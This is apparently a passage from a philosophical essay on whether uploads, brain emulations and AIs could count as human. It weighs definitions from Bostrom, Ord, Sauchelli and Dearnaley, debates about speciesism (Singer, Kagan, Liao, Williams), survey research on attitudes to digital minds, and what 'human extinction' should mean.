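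Bostrom can still call the paperclip factories an existential catastrophe, because his definition of one also covers the permanent loss of most of our potential for desirable development. The factories meet that definition because they are undesirable, regardless of whether they count as part of humanity. An axiom that the future must stay human doesn't require the future to be desirable, so the factories would satisfy it under Bostrom's meaning of "humanity".

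The philosopher Toby Ord is more selective. In *The Precipice* (2020) he says "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, meaning beings who can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Ord thinks other beings matter too, but he singles out humans because they are the only ones we know of who can look at the world and decide to do what is best. If humans disappeared, perhaps nobody would be left to do it.

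The raccoons' descendants are not part of humanity in Ord's sense, because we didn't give rise to them, and neither is a machine that cannot grasp a moral reason. But a human murderer is a moral agent, since he could have acted on the reasons against murder. A machine with the same ability might wipe us out knowing that this was wrong, and it would still be part of humanity. The unfeeling system is harder to classify. It might one day be the whole of humanity if it could respond to moral reasons, but nobody knows whether something without any experience could do that or could only imitate a being that does.

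### Machines as children

Others think of intelligent machines as humanity's children. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the idea famous in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which he expected the machines to grow up, outdo us and inherit the world. The economist Robin Hanson, who has taken up the phrase, argues that artificial minds will descend from us much as our great-grandchildren will, because we make them and they take on much of our culture. Our biological descendants will probably also have values that would shock us, so Hanson doesn't think strangeness is enough reason to disown the machines.

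The comparison correctly shows that descent can work without genes, since adoptive parents pass on their language, religion and cooking. But an adopted child was already human, and a puppy raised with equal devotion joins the family without becoming human. Being made or raised by humans might therefore make a machine *ours* without making it human, and Hanson's argument depends only on the machine being ours.

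Someone who holds the continuity form of the axiom could ask only that the future belong to our children, of whatever kind. That would be a different axiom, and it would need an account of which machines count as our children, since counting everything humans make would include thermostats.

### Sauchelli's challenge

Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (2025), asks who people mean when they say that AI might destroy "us". He assumes that "us" and "humanity" mean the same beings in this debate, since we care about humanity's survival partly because it is our own. People who worry about AI then need a notion of "us" that includes some of our descendants but excludes some dangerous AIs. If it didn't exclude those AIs, a machine that killed every biological human could be one of us, and the event would be more like a civil war with a survivor than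 an extinction.

To show why the notion has to be wide, Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage leads all our successors to develop heritable traits that biologists rightly treat as the marks of a new species. These successors still appreciate most of our culture, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. He suspects that at least some people who worry about AI would deny that we had gone extinct.

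He therefore defines a property, *H*, that a being has if it belongs to *Homo sapiens* or is a biological organism of another kind that is properly related to *Homo sapiens*. In symbols,

*H*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) or (*O*(*x*) and *R*(*x*)),

where *S* means belonging to our species, *O* being a biological organism, and *R* being properly related to us. The relation can include ancestry, and it can also include being our cultural successor, with whatever abilities that takes.

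The gene-edited descendant probably has *H*, while Ruth's upload, the blended emulation and every AI without a living body lack it. Machines lack *H* almost entirely because of *O*. If *R* were only a matter of culture and we deleted *O*, the AI trained on human writing would have a good claim to *H*, since such systems already speak our languages, discuss our novels and help improve our technology.

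*H* fails if the psychological view is correct, because we could then stop being organisms and still survive. If everyone uploaded successfully, nobody would have *H*, so humanity would be extinct by that definition even though everyone had survived. As Sauchelli points out, transhumanists who expect to survive as uploads have to give up either that expectation or *H*.

Some supporters of the psychological view think that minds like ours require living nerve tissue. They could replace *H* with a modified property, *H\**, which also includes beings with a biological nervous system of the right sort. But the nerve tissue would then matter only because the laws of nature happen to require it for the mind. Sauchelli thinks these philosophers might not mind, as long as *H\** picks out the right beings. That seems fair for practical purposes. A zoologist could identify the animals with kidneys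 by looking for hearts, even though having a heart isn't the same as having kidneys.

Animalists have a different problem, because if each of us is essentially a member of *Homo sapiens*, none of us can belong to the new species in the example. They could say instead that we are essentially living organisms of any species properly related to *Homo sapiens*, a view Sauchelli calls H-animalism. He doubts that an open-ended list of species, joined by "or", is a plausible account of anyone's basic nature.

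H-animalism also has a strange implication in another of his cases. The environment deteriorates so badly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. Everyone's brain survives, and they may later return to living bodies. An H-animalist has to call this our extinction, even if the operations went perfectly, because the organisms have not survived, though most people who worry about extinction would probably call it a rescue.

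### When an AI would be one of us

Sauchelli then asks whether a superintelligent AI, one far better than any human at achieving its ends, could be one of us. He doesn't think superintelligence itself is an obstacle, because we also achieve ends by choosing means, and the AI would seem to differ only in degree.

On animalism and H-animalism, an AI that isn't a living thing can't be one of us. On a psychological view that requires nerve tissue, an AI could be one of us only if engineers built it partly from such tissue, which is rarely what people worried about AI have in mind. But if functionalism is true, some AIs might count as our "exceptionally gifted brethren". In that case, if a pandemic that the AIs didn't cause killed every biological human, the survival of those AIs could mean that not all of us had died. Sauchelli doubts that today's AIs are among us, because he isn't convinced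 that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that makes us what we are. He adds that they might still deserve moral recognition, as some animals do.

His method has a gap, though. Knowing what kind of thing you and I are doesn't settle who belongs to the group we care about, because that kind may be far larger than the group. A Martian with no connection to Earth could have all the features he lists for the psychological view: continuous memories, intentions, plans and character, together with consciousness. If that made the Martian one of us, we would survive any disaster on Earth as long as one such Martian was alive. We could also require the mind to be properly related to humans, but then that relation, rather than the theory of what we are, would exclude the Martian.

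The theory also confuses the survival of people with the survival of humanity. Sauchelli treats "us" as the sum of you, me and everyone else, and concludes that if we need continuous memories to survive, a mass interruption of memory would be a further existential risk. Suppose a virus erased everyone's memories overnight but left them otherwise healthy. On that view, none of us would exist in the morning. Yet there would be eight billion living people, and it would be odd to say that humanity was extinct. Humanity has outlived everyone born in the eighteenth century, so it can last even when none of its earlier members do.

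This matters because the axiom's continuity form concerns humanity. We can use a theory of personal identity to decide whether Ruth survives her scan, but not whether a world of uploads would be a human world.

### The dilemma of width

The trouble with *H* is an instance of a more general problem for anyone who wants to include uploads and exclude AIs:

1. Ruth's upload is human.
2. It has no living body and nobody gave birth to it, so something else makes it human, such as its mind, its culture or its human origin.
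3. Some possible human-made intelligence has that feature too.
4. Anything that has the feature that makes the upload human is itself human.
5. Therefore some possible human-made intelligence is human.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Those who define "human" biologically reject the first premise, and accept that Ruth loses her standing when she uploads. The second is hard to deny. The fourth is close to a truism, because if two beings had the feature and only one were human, something else would have to make the difference. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* applies a similar idea to ethics, called the Difference Test. Under this test, anyone who gives one kind of being more moral consideration than another should be able to point to a relevant difference between them, or else invite suspicion of bias.

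That leaves the third premise. Its truth depends on the feature:

| Feature | Ruth's upload | Human-made intelligences |
|---|---|---|
| Living human body | No | No |
| Birth to a human mother | No | No |
| Human culture | Yes | Yes, if they learned from human writing |
| Made by humans | Yes | Yes |
| Human kind of mind | Yes | Possible, if engineers design a mind that works like ours |
| Copied from a human brain | Yes | No |

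The entry for a human kind of mind is the most contentious. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* argues that brain emulations would matter morally because of how they compute, whatever they were made of, and that language models share some of the relevant features. In particular, researchers have found that these models represent emotions in patterns with the same geometric structure as human feelings. The essay treats this as necessary for moral consideration and doesn't claim that it is sufficient. It is certainly not enough to make a mind human. But the premise only requires that a human kind of mind be possible, and if a brain's organisation can run on a computer at all, engineers could in principle write such a mind without scanning anyone.

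The conclusion is less alarming than it sounds, because only *some* human-made intelligence would be human. If the feature is a human kind of mind, that intelligence would have to be organised like ours. The paperclip maker would still be excluded, unless it happened to think as we do. Someone who already accepts Ruth's upload might well accept an artificial mind that worked the same way and had the same fears.

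They would then have to drop Sauchelli's requirement that the definition keep dangerous AIs out, but that was never a reasonable requirement for a definition of "human", because humans are dangerous too. Roger Dearnaley, a scientist and engineer who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what people want), gives an example in *3. Uploading* (2023). An upload of someone with Joseph Stalin's morals would have entirely human desires, and it could copy itself, think faster than anyone and improve its own mind. Dearnaley considers uploading more dangerous than AI for this reason. If uploads are human, so is this one, and we would need another reason to keep it from power.

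### Copied from a human brain

Only the last row of the table separates all uploads from all human-made intelligences. It does so by definition, but that might still be the right place to draw the line. Someone who holds the axiom could say that a being is human if it belongs to *Homo sapiens*, or if somebody made it by copying the brain of a being that is human.

The second clause can apply to its own results, so a copy of Ruth's upload is human, as is a copy of that copy. Like biological descent, repeated copying allows a great deal of change. Suppose each round of copying changes a random 0.1 per cent of the settings. After 1,000 rounds, about 37 per cent of Ruth's original settings remain (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and after 5,000, fewer than 1 per cent do. The last copy may be no more like Ruth than a stranger is, or may not think in a recognisable way at all. Requiring each copy to be close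 to the one before would not prevent this, because each already differs from the one before in only 0.1 per cent of its settings.

The blended emulation shows that the rule is also unclear about how much copying it requires. Its engineers copied many brains, so the rule would have to say "brains". If Emma's long adjustment by trial and error replaced nearly every setting, the main thing left from the scans is the general layout of a human brain. Mina's engineers gave her the same layout from their general knowledge of biology. It would be strange to count Emma as human but not Mina just because Emma's layout came from scans.

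An AI trained on human writing is supposed to be the clear case of a non-human. But human brains produced that writing, so one might say that training copies them indirectly. The obvious answer is that a copy has to reproduce how a brain works rather than what it produces. This test excludes today's language models, but it may not clearly classify every future mind.

Copying a brain and training a model to imitate a person may not be separate methods. Technicians who had only a wiring map of Ruth's brain might tune the missing connection strengths until the upload talked and moved as she did in recordings. They would have copied part of the result and trained the rest. With a poorer map they would train more of it, and with no map they would be training a model on her behaviour alone. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes something like this last method, training a system to imitate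 a particular human. It describes the biggest obstacle as setting up the training so that the system has to predict only the person and not the world around her. Dearnaley would call the result an upload if it were accurate enough, even if the system was first trained on people in general and looks nothing like a brain inside.

So there are many borderline cases between copying and training. A holder of the axiom could draw a line, as with the thousand operations, but would also have to explain why copying matters. Suppose engineers designing a new neighbour for Mina happen to write a file identical, bit for bit, to the scan of Ruth. The two files would run identically, and the minds would have the same memories and make the same plea not to be switched off. On this rule, only the mind from the scan is human. If a technician mixed up the two drives, no examination of the minds could show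 which came from the scan.

Origins do matter for some things. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, and people will pay more for their grandmother's ring than for an identical one from a shop. Someone who wants the human story to continue might reasonably care which mind came out of it. Copying is therefore a more natural criterion for the continuity form of the axiom than for the priority form. When the question is whose pain comes first, it is much harder to see why the technician would need to know where a mind came from.

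### Favouring evolved minds

Dearnaley's series *AI, Alignment, and Ethics* distinguishes minds by where their drives came from. He argues that once engineers can reliably give AI a goal, it should serve members of intelligent species whose drives came from natural selection, and very accurate emulations of them. In *After Alignment* (2023), a dialogue with Seth Herd, another writer on alignment, he says these ideas began as background for an unpublished trilogy of science-fiction novels.

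Dearnaley's *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* (2024) argues that evolved beings have purposes of their own, such as staying alive and looking after their children. A constructed being gets its purpose from its maker or, if the maker was also constructed, from an evolved being further back. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), he compares AI to a beaver's dam, which has no offspring and which evolution has shaped for the beaver's benefit. In his view, a well-made AI would care about our well-being, and about its own only as a means to ours. It would decline moral weight if we offered it, rather like the cow in Douglas Adams's novels that wants to be eaten and says so.

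Dearnaley would give moral weight to creatures made of silicon rather than carbon if they bred and evolved in the physical world, though he thinks creating them could lead to our extinction. Ruth's upload qualifies because it has the drives that evolution gave Ruth, and editing it into a contented servant would be brainwashing. A language model doesn't qualify, although it has learned from human writing to act as if it wanted to survive. He describes such a model as a stage on which many characters appear, each with its own wish to live, while the model itself has none. It isn't clear whether a character dies when the conversation ends or when the company retires the model.

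This proposal is about who should have moral weight, so it isn't quite a definition of "human". It covers intelligent aliens, and Dearnaley would also include animals that people had raised to human intelligence. But someone who holds the axiom could adapt it by saying a being is human if its drives come from *human* evolution, through birth or copying. That would include uploads, exclude the paperclip maker, and give a reason for the difference.

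The adapted version depends on copying more than it appears to. Suppose one copy of a language model is trained on a lifetime of recordings of a real woman, and another copy on equally detailed recordings of a fictional one. Each plays a single character with a steady wish to live, so the remark about the stage no longer separates them. If the imitation is good enough, the first is an upload by Dearnaley's standard and the second is an artefact. Both got most of their human drives from the same earlier training on people in general, so the remaining difference is that the first is a copy of a real person.

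Minds that aren't copies of any one person also pose a problem. A commenter on the 2025 essay asked whether an emulation of a new person would have moral status, and Dearnaley's reply discussed uploads of existing people. He would give each original body one vote, which all copies of that person must share. It is unclear how this rule applies to Emma, who has either no original body or several thousand. In his dialogue with Dearnaley, Herd objects that two uploads of one woman who had lived apart for a thousand years would clearly be different people and shouldn't have to share a vote. Dearnaley concedes that the rule is only a partial solution, meant to discourage people from copying themselves to win elections.

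Another commenter rejected the whole approach, holding that a conscious being's suffering matters wherever its drives came from. Dearnaley argues partly that granting rights to a superhuman AI with its own ambitions could get everyone killed. The commenter answered that we can care about such a being without letting it loose, for instance by storing it safely until we know how to look after it. Dearnaley did not object. He also accepts that it may be sensible to give moral weight to unaligned AIs of roughly human ability that behave like humans. This is a large concession, because those AIs are no more a product of evolution than the ones he excludes, so he is now sorting AIs by how powerful they are and what they want.

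The gene-edited descendant is a problem for Dearnaley too. Suppose her parents had edited her genes so that she cared only about their comfort. Natural selection would no longer explain her deepest drives, and she would turn down moral weight, as Adams's cow would. Dearnaley allows that a being's moral weight might vary if somebody had greatly modified its evolved drives, but he leaves the details open. On a strict reading of the adapted definition, she isn't human, even though she would still have human parents and a human body, and most people would think her parents had done something terrible to her.

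## Why being human should matter at all

Most of us would condemn parents who edited their daughter to care only about their comfort, and we would not first ask whether she was still human. This is a problem for the priority form of the axiom, which holds that humans matter more than other beings. Even if we could say exactly who is human, it would not follow that the distinction matters morally, and many philosophers think it doesn't.

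### Speciesism and the argument from marginal cases

The best known of these philosophers is Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) made the word "speciesism" famous. Richard Ryder had coined it to draw a parallel with racism, as Jaquet (2025) recalls in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer argues that we ignore or discount the interests of animals that can feel, merely because they aren't human, and that this bias resembles racism and sexism in important respects. He thinks we should give similar interests equal weight, no matter whose they are. That doesn't require equal treatment, since a pig has no interest in voting, but it does mean that a pig's pain counts as much as a similar pain in a person. The charge has since spread to arguments about machines, and Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist".

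The obvious defence is that humans have something animals lack. The argument from marginal cases, an early version of which appears in the third-century philosopher Porphyry, is meant to block it:

1. If every human matters more than every animal, some feature that all humans have and all animals lack must explain why.
2. Belonging to the human species can't be that feature, any more than belonging to a race could be.
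3. The feature must therefore be a mental ability.
4. Some humans, such as newborn babies and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, have no mental ability that all animals lack.
5. Therefore it is false that every human matters more than every animal.

The conclusion doesn't settle whether we should treat animals better or some humans worse. Singer mainly wants better treatment for animals, but he also thinks killing a newborn is less serious than killing someone aware of having a past and a future. The argument uses real people as examples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* contrasts the intense debate about the standing of people with cognitive disabilities with the general acceptance that people with physical disabilities are everyone's equals.

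Artificial minds make the argument harder to resist. A pig has fewer mental abilities than most humans, so a defender of human priority can at least point to the typical human. But Ruth's upload might have every ability that Ruth had. If reason and language are what make humans matter more, then the upload matters as much as we do, and more than a man whose brain damage has left him without either.

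One reply is that a being's moral standing depends on what is normal for its kind. The philosopher Tibor Machan observed that a broken chair is still a chair, and argued that humans who cannot reason likewise still belong to a kind that can. James Rachels answered that, by the same rule, a university should turn away a chimpanzee that had somehow learned to read and write, because reading isn't normal for chimpanzees. MacLean (2025), in *Rethinking the Value of Humanity*, adds that anyone who holds this view has to explain why moral value should pass to relatives who haven't earned it, as a royal title does. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to Emma, the emulation blended from thousands of brains, because she may be the only one of her kind, in which case whatever she can do is normal for it.

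### People who could have been persons

The philosopher Shelly Kagan long accepted Singer's charge and then came to doubt it. He pointed out that nobody thinks Superman matters less for belonging to another species, and concluded that most of us favour persons, meaning beings who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational. To cover humans who are not persons, he suggested that it also counts for something if a being *could have been* one. A man who suffered brain damage before birth could have been a person had he developed normally, whereas a dog could not. On this view, which Kagan calls modal personism, the man's interests count for more than the dog's, even if their minds are now much alike. Kagan isn't confident that the view can survive scrutiny.

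*Modal Personhood and Moral Status* (DeGrazia, 2016) compares the man to a kicker in American football who misses a field goal by inches. His fans may reasonably feel worse than if he had missed by yards, but his team still gets no points. DeGrazia also describes two infants born without the upper parts of their brains. One lost them through an accident of development in the womb. The other's genes never allowed for them, and on Kagan's assumptions he could not have existed with different genes. Only the first could have been a person, so modal personism ranks that infant above the other, although neither will ever have an experience.

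Kagan restricts the idea to beings who have lost their chance of becoming persons. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, objects that this leaves out healthy newborns, who still have that chance, and that nobody can believe they matter less than an infant born without most of its brain. Kagan could also include everyone who might yet become a person. But suppose scientists found a gene sequence that made a dog's brain grow new tissue, so that over several years the dog became a person. Ordinary dogs would then have the same sort of potential as babies. One could reply that a baby's potential comes from within while the dog's comes from a laboratory, but McMahan thinks this is only a difference of degree.

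Kagan's view also applies to minds that run on computers. If technicians botched Ruth's upload and it ran at the mental level of a dog, it would still be something that could have been a person. On the wider version of the view, Emma would qualify during her long training, before she could think coherently. Kagan's view may be right, but it protects persons and near-persons of every sort, so it doesn't support an axiom about humans.

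### Liao's genetic account

The philosopher S. Matthew Liao (2008) argues in *The Basis of Human Moral Status* that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency. Newborns have this basis, and so do most people whose injuries or illnesses will always prevent them from acting as moral agents. An animal with the same genetic basis would have rights too, so Liao isn't simply favouring his own species. On his account, if a human and a turtle are both about to be hit by a car and we can save only one, we should save the human.

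Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, uses an imaginary girl named Betsy to test Liao's claim that having the genes that form the basis of moral agency is sufficient for having rights. Doctors tell Betsy's parents that a genetic disorder will prevent her from ever being a moral agent, but that she still has those genes. Months later, the doctors call to say they mixed up the test results and Betsy lacks one of the genes. Her mind is the same as it was before the call, but Liao's reason for giving her rights no longer applies. Liao doesn't claim that the genes are necessary for rights, so Betsy might have rights on other grounds, but it is odd that her parents should need to look for any.

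Liao allows that a machine could have rights if it contained something that worked like the genes underlying moral agency. Grau imagines a lawnmower that has suitable hardware and software but is permanently damaged, so it can never think or feel. On this view, the lawnmower would have rights and a gorilla might not. Grau suspects that we value the genetic basis of moral agency for what it usually produces. If so, it has no special value when it cannot produce anything. In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) maintains that these objections do not refute his account, and he criticises the speciesism that Grau prefers.

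Either way, Liao's condition doesn't match the boundary between humans and non-humans. Mina, who grew up in a simulated town, has simulated genes that function as ours do. Ruth's upload is a harder case, because a brain scan copies the developed brain without the genetic instructions for growing it, but the upload may already be a moral agent and so hardly needs the genes.

### Williams on the human prejudice

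Kagan and Liao accept that being human can't be enough by itself. Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, thinks that it can, and that it is confused to demand something further.

Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything matters, whereas Renaissance thinkers believed that humans mattered to God or to the universe, either as its finest creatures or as its most wretched sinners. It doesn't follow from Williams's view that we are insignificant. Someone who feels worthless when looking at the stars imagines that humanity has failed a test of cosmic importance, but there was never such a test. We matter from our own point of view, and favouring humans need express no more than that. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware they are.

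Williams then asks his critics why being rational or self-aware should be a reason to protect somebody if being human is not. If they answer that we value these properties, the same is true of being human. If they answer that the world is simply better for containing rational beings, they have brought back cosmic importance and are treating our best features as if these were "being cheered on by the universe", when nature's most spectacular achievement might just as well be the variety of insects.

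Singer's answer is that suffering matters, and many utilitarians explain this with an imaginary observer who takes in everyone's suffering impartially. Williams thinks this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer's reply that he has never counted only suffering, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who also took in the world's pleasures to want to destroy it. Grau defends Williams on the grounds that no sane creature could feel all that pain and find the pleasures much consolation. Singer seems to have the better of this exchange, because an impartial judge has to weigh suffering but not necessarily undergo it, just as a nurse can decide which patient most needs morphine without being in agony herself.

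Williams's essay ends by imagining aliens who come to Earth. They are benevolent, reasonable and fairly good-looking, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. Long experience has taught them that a species with too much pride or cultural independence causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Humans would presumably split into collaborators and resisters. Williams expects the resisters to appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. He thinks we already have this ethical idea and use it constantly, but rarely have to spell it out because no other creature we deal with can appeal to *its* species.

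Williams then imagines the aliens concluding, after careful study, that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. A human collaborator who hesitated at that point couldn't be sure she wasn't giving in to one more selfish prejudice. Williams says the only question left is "Which side are you on?" Others, including the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, have since brought his argument into the debate about human extinction.

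Williams does not intend this to excuse cruelty to animals. He regards sympathy with them as part of a humane outlook, and he grants that opponents of speciesism are often right about particular policies.

### Singer's answer, and the comparison with racism

Singer answers the question about sides, which Grau also quotes, by saying that he is on "the side that does what is right". He finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever see no alternative to removing us. But if there were none, he thinks it would be courageous to overcome our tribal instincts and accept the verdict. Another critic, Julian Savulescu, says that self-interest could justify fighting back even if morality didn't. He also allows that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior beings rather than continue the human line.

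Williams's dilemma about the aliens is serious mainly for opponents of speciesism who would sacrifice anyone's rights for enough total welfare. Other opponents can join the resistance without preferring humans. People would also resist a benevolent human government that planned to edit their personalities, and they would appeal to their right to run their own lives, not to their species. Intelligent aliens could have the same right.

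Williams also argues that favouring humans is unlike racism, because racists have seldom treated "he's black" as a sufficient reason. When challenged, they made up others, such as false claims about intelligence. People who favour humans are usually content to say "it's a human being". Savulescu replies that racists could also give race as their only reason, and Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not every way they could. Grau's reading seems fair to Williams, but a racist who offered no excuses would still be a racist. Jaquet makes a related point with Buck, a white man who treats white people better because he disrespects black people. Buck has never thought about anyone's moral worth, but he is plainly a racist. So the holder of an axiom can't escape the charge of prejudice just by saying that the axiom expresses loyalty and doesn't rank anyone's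 worth.

Williams has a better argument, that animals can't answer us. The only moral question about our relations with them is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who thinks that way about black people is already prejudiced. But this difference disappears once Ruth's upload can speak. She could ask why her pain counts for less than it did last week. If we said "because you aren't human", she could give the reply that Williams associates with racism, "what has that got to do with it?" He recognised that intelligent aliens would raise a new kind of question. Uploads, who used to be our neighbours, would raise it too.

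### Substrate, origin and relevant differences

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, proposed two principles in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Under these principles, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience also have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of, or only in how they came into existence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the principle about material to the rejection of racism. For the principle about origin, they point out that even people who condemn human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would matter as much as any other.

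Neither of these principles implies that a computer can be conscious, so someone who thinks that Ruth's upload feels nothing can accept both and still deny it any standing. But if the upload does feel what Ruth felt, the principles rule out ranking it lower because it runs on silicon or because it came from a clinic. And if engineers happened to write a file identical to Ruth's scan, the resulting mind would have the same standing as the upload.

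The Difference Test comes from an argument that the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza make in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* and restate in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020):

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them that explains why.
2. There could be AIs that differ from humans in no relevant respect.
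3. Therefore there could be AIs that deserve as much moral consideration as humans.

They mean machines that reason as we do and can feel joy and suffering. On their view, only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, so a being's body matters only through its effects on these. They consider the objection that an AI's death would be less serious because someone could restore it from a backup. They mainly reply that engineers could make an AI as fragile and irreplaceable as any of us. They add that long-lived AIs might have more to lose. If an eighty-year-old woman had ten years left and her artificial twin had a thousand, the twin's destruction would arguably be the greater tragedy. They also think we would probably owe the AIs we made more than we owe human strangers, as parents owe more to their own children.

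Williams would question the claim that being human is irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza appeal partly to science fiction, whose readers have learned to sympathise with robots and sentient spaceships, but Williams used science fiction to prompt the opposite reaction. Fiction can't settle whether being human matters, since an author can make almost anyone sympathetic.

Someone can agree that a conscious upload has the same moral status as a human and still claim a special duty to humans, provided that being human is enough like being family. A father may carry his own son out of a fire before a stranger's child because he has a special duty to his son, even though both children have the same moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept duties of this kind, and Schwitzgebel and Garza count parenthood and citizenship among the social properties that may be morally relevant.

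### Loyalty to an uploaded relative

Ruth's husband would find the comparison with family awkward, because Ruth is his family. Suppose the upload remembers their wedding, asks about his knee and is afraid of the dark. If loyalty to humans is supposed to resemble loyalty to relatives, he would find it strange to have to put a human stranger before her.

The loyalty Williams describes can probably extend to her. Savulescu imagines us discovering that half the human population is silicon-based. He doubts that we would care, and infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau thinks the example shows only that the biologist's idea of a species doesn't matter. In the everyday sense of "human", which is older than genetics and has moral attitudes built into it, the silicon-based half would still be human.

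Jaquet says much the same about two cases from the philosopher Travis Timmerman. Anomaly is a baby who has human parents and looks human, but a huge mutation means that she could never have children with a human, and her mind will never develop beyond a dog's. Innocent Irene is a woman with normal human DNA and a similar mental disability. A mad scientist has made her look exactly like a dog. Defining humans by their genes would exclude Anomaly, and defining them by their appearance would exclude Irene. Jaquet expects people who favour humans to insist that both are human and conclude that the definitions are wrong.

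This makes loyalty more inclusive than a biological test, but also less predictable. It could extend to the silicon neighbours, who had lived among us all along, and to Anomaly and Irene, who have human parents. Williams remarks that human peoples can blend through intermarriage in a way that we and the aliens could not, and Ruth's upload would already be married to one of us. Emma has no such connection to anybody, although her mind might be just as human. An unfeeling chatbot that had learned to imitate Ruth, however, might win her husband's complete loyalty. Loyalty based on attachment can therefore exclude someone who suffers and include something that doesn't. A man can marry a foreigner and still dislike foreigners, and Ruth's husband might likewise be loyal to her upload and to no other.

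### What people think

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues reported four studies with about 950 participants. Participants read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines, which replace his neurons one by one and copy each onto a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the machine. People who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared more about moral purity, condemned him more strongly, while those who knew more science fiction were more approving. The studies measured attitudes to what the scientist did, so they don't show whether people thought the mind in the computer was human. They do suggest that intuitions about uploads depend partly on how squeamish people are and how much science fiction they know, which is a reason not to rely on those intuitions too heavily.

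Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked in *Humans First* (2022) why people rank humans above animals. In six studies with about 2,200 participants, most people prioritised humans even over animals described as having equal or greater mental abilities. Mental abilities still made some difference, but participants thought they mattered more in animals than in humans. So Kagan is probably wrong that most people favour persons rather than humans. Many participants also judged that every creature should put its own species first, which is close to Williams's idea of loyalty. Others thought humans had higher value in an absolute sense. Other research has found that people who favour humans over animals are also more likely to hold racist and sexist attitudes. This supports Singer's comparison as a claim about psychology, but it can't show that the attitudes are equally unjustified.

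Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 838 Americans. More people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AIs with subjective experience, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median participant put the chance that a computer could in principle have experiences at 90 per cent, and the chance that such a computer would exist by 2050 at 50 per cent. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but expected the first such system to use machine learning. They predicted moderate public support for protecting such minds from harm within ten years of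 the first one, and little support for giving them full civil rights. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the subject seriously. The participants' predictions about public opinion may also be wrong.

### A claim about value or a declaration of loyalty

If the axiom is a claim about value, it means that humans are worth more than other beings no matter who is judging. Its holder owes an explanation of why to anyone who can ask, including Ruth's upload. A standard based on mental abilities would exclude some humans and include some machines, and so would one based on the features that Kagan and Liao propose. The holder can reply that the axiom is a starting point and needs no explanation, but a white supremacist could say the same, and an upload would have no reason to believe either of them.

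The human-centred axiom is more defensible as a declaration of loyalty. Its holder needs only to be human and to care about humans, and can accept that humans have no objectively special status. This reading also fits some defences of the axiom. When Hoel writes that the bodies at Pompeii move us because we recognise their lives, he is describing an attachment. Jonas is harder to read this way, because he wanted a metaphysical ground for humanity's duty to continue existing.

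Anyone who defends the axiom as a form of loyalty to humans has to accept a weaker version of it than usual. Loyalty to my children justifies spending my savings on them, but not taking a stranger's kidney for one of them. Similarly, loyalty to humans might justify rescuing a human before a conscious upload, but it would not justify torturing the upload to amuse a human. Giving humans absolute priority, so that their smallest interest outweighs everything else, goes well beyond any loyalty we admire in families or nations.

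If loyalty to our own kind justifies putting humans first, then aliens, uploads or conscious machines would be equally justified in putting their own kind first. We could bargain with them or fight them, but we could not tell them they were wrong to favour their own kind.

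## What counts as the end of humanity, and when it is a catastrophe

People who are loyal to humans usually want humans to exist in the future, and almost everyone says they oppose human extinction. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The philosopher Émile Torres (2023) warns in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* that some signatories didn't mean what most readers would take "extinction" to mean. Most people fear that our species will disappear, while others fear only that it will disappear without leaving the right successors. Torres (2025) adds in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that even someone who would be glad to see something better replace our species can say they oppose "human extinction",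 just as someone who wants to preserve it can.

### Three events that can come apart

"The end of humanity" can refer to any of three events:

- The last member of *Homo sapiens* dies.
- Humanity ends, in whatever sense of "humanity" the speaker cares about.
- The future loses most of the value it could have had.

If an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow and nothing like us ever evolved again, all three would probably happen at once, but each can happen without the others.

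Suppose that gene editing spreads until only one unedited person is left. She dies of old age, survived by edited great-grandchildren who speak her language and run her farm. If a species is defined by its members' ability to interbreed, and edited people could not have had children with unedited people, then *Homo sapiens* has died out. Yet most people would probably say that humanity had carried on, and the future may be as good as ever.

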